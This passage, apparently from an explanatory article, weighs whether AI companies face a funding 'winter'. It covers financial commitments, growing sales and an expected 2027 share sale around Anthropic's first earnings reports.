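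The case for a winter is strongest for companies with large financial commitments and no other business. Several conditions that preceded earlier collapses are also partly present, such as systems performing worse on ordinary work than in tests. However, sales are growing rapidly, some funders don't depend on AI, and the systems were still improving while share prices fell. If customers keep paying, a deep fall in share prices and a few major bankruptcies seem more likely than a general loss of research funding.

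Anthropic's accounts will soon provide a better test than its share price. The National reports that the research firm PitchBook expects 2027 to be the weakest year in its forecast for Anthropic, as early shareholders become free to sell in stages around the company's first earnings reports. American companies must state their research and development spending in their accounts, so outsiders will be able to see any cut.
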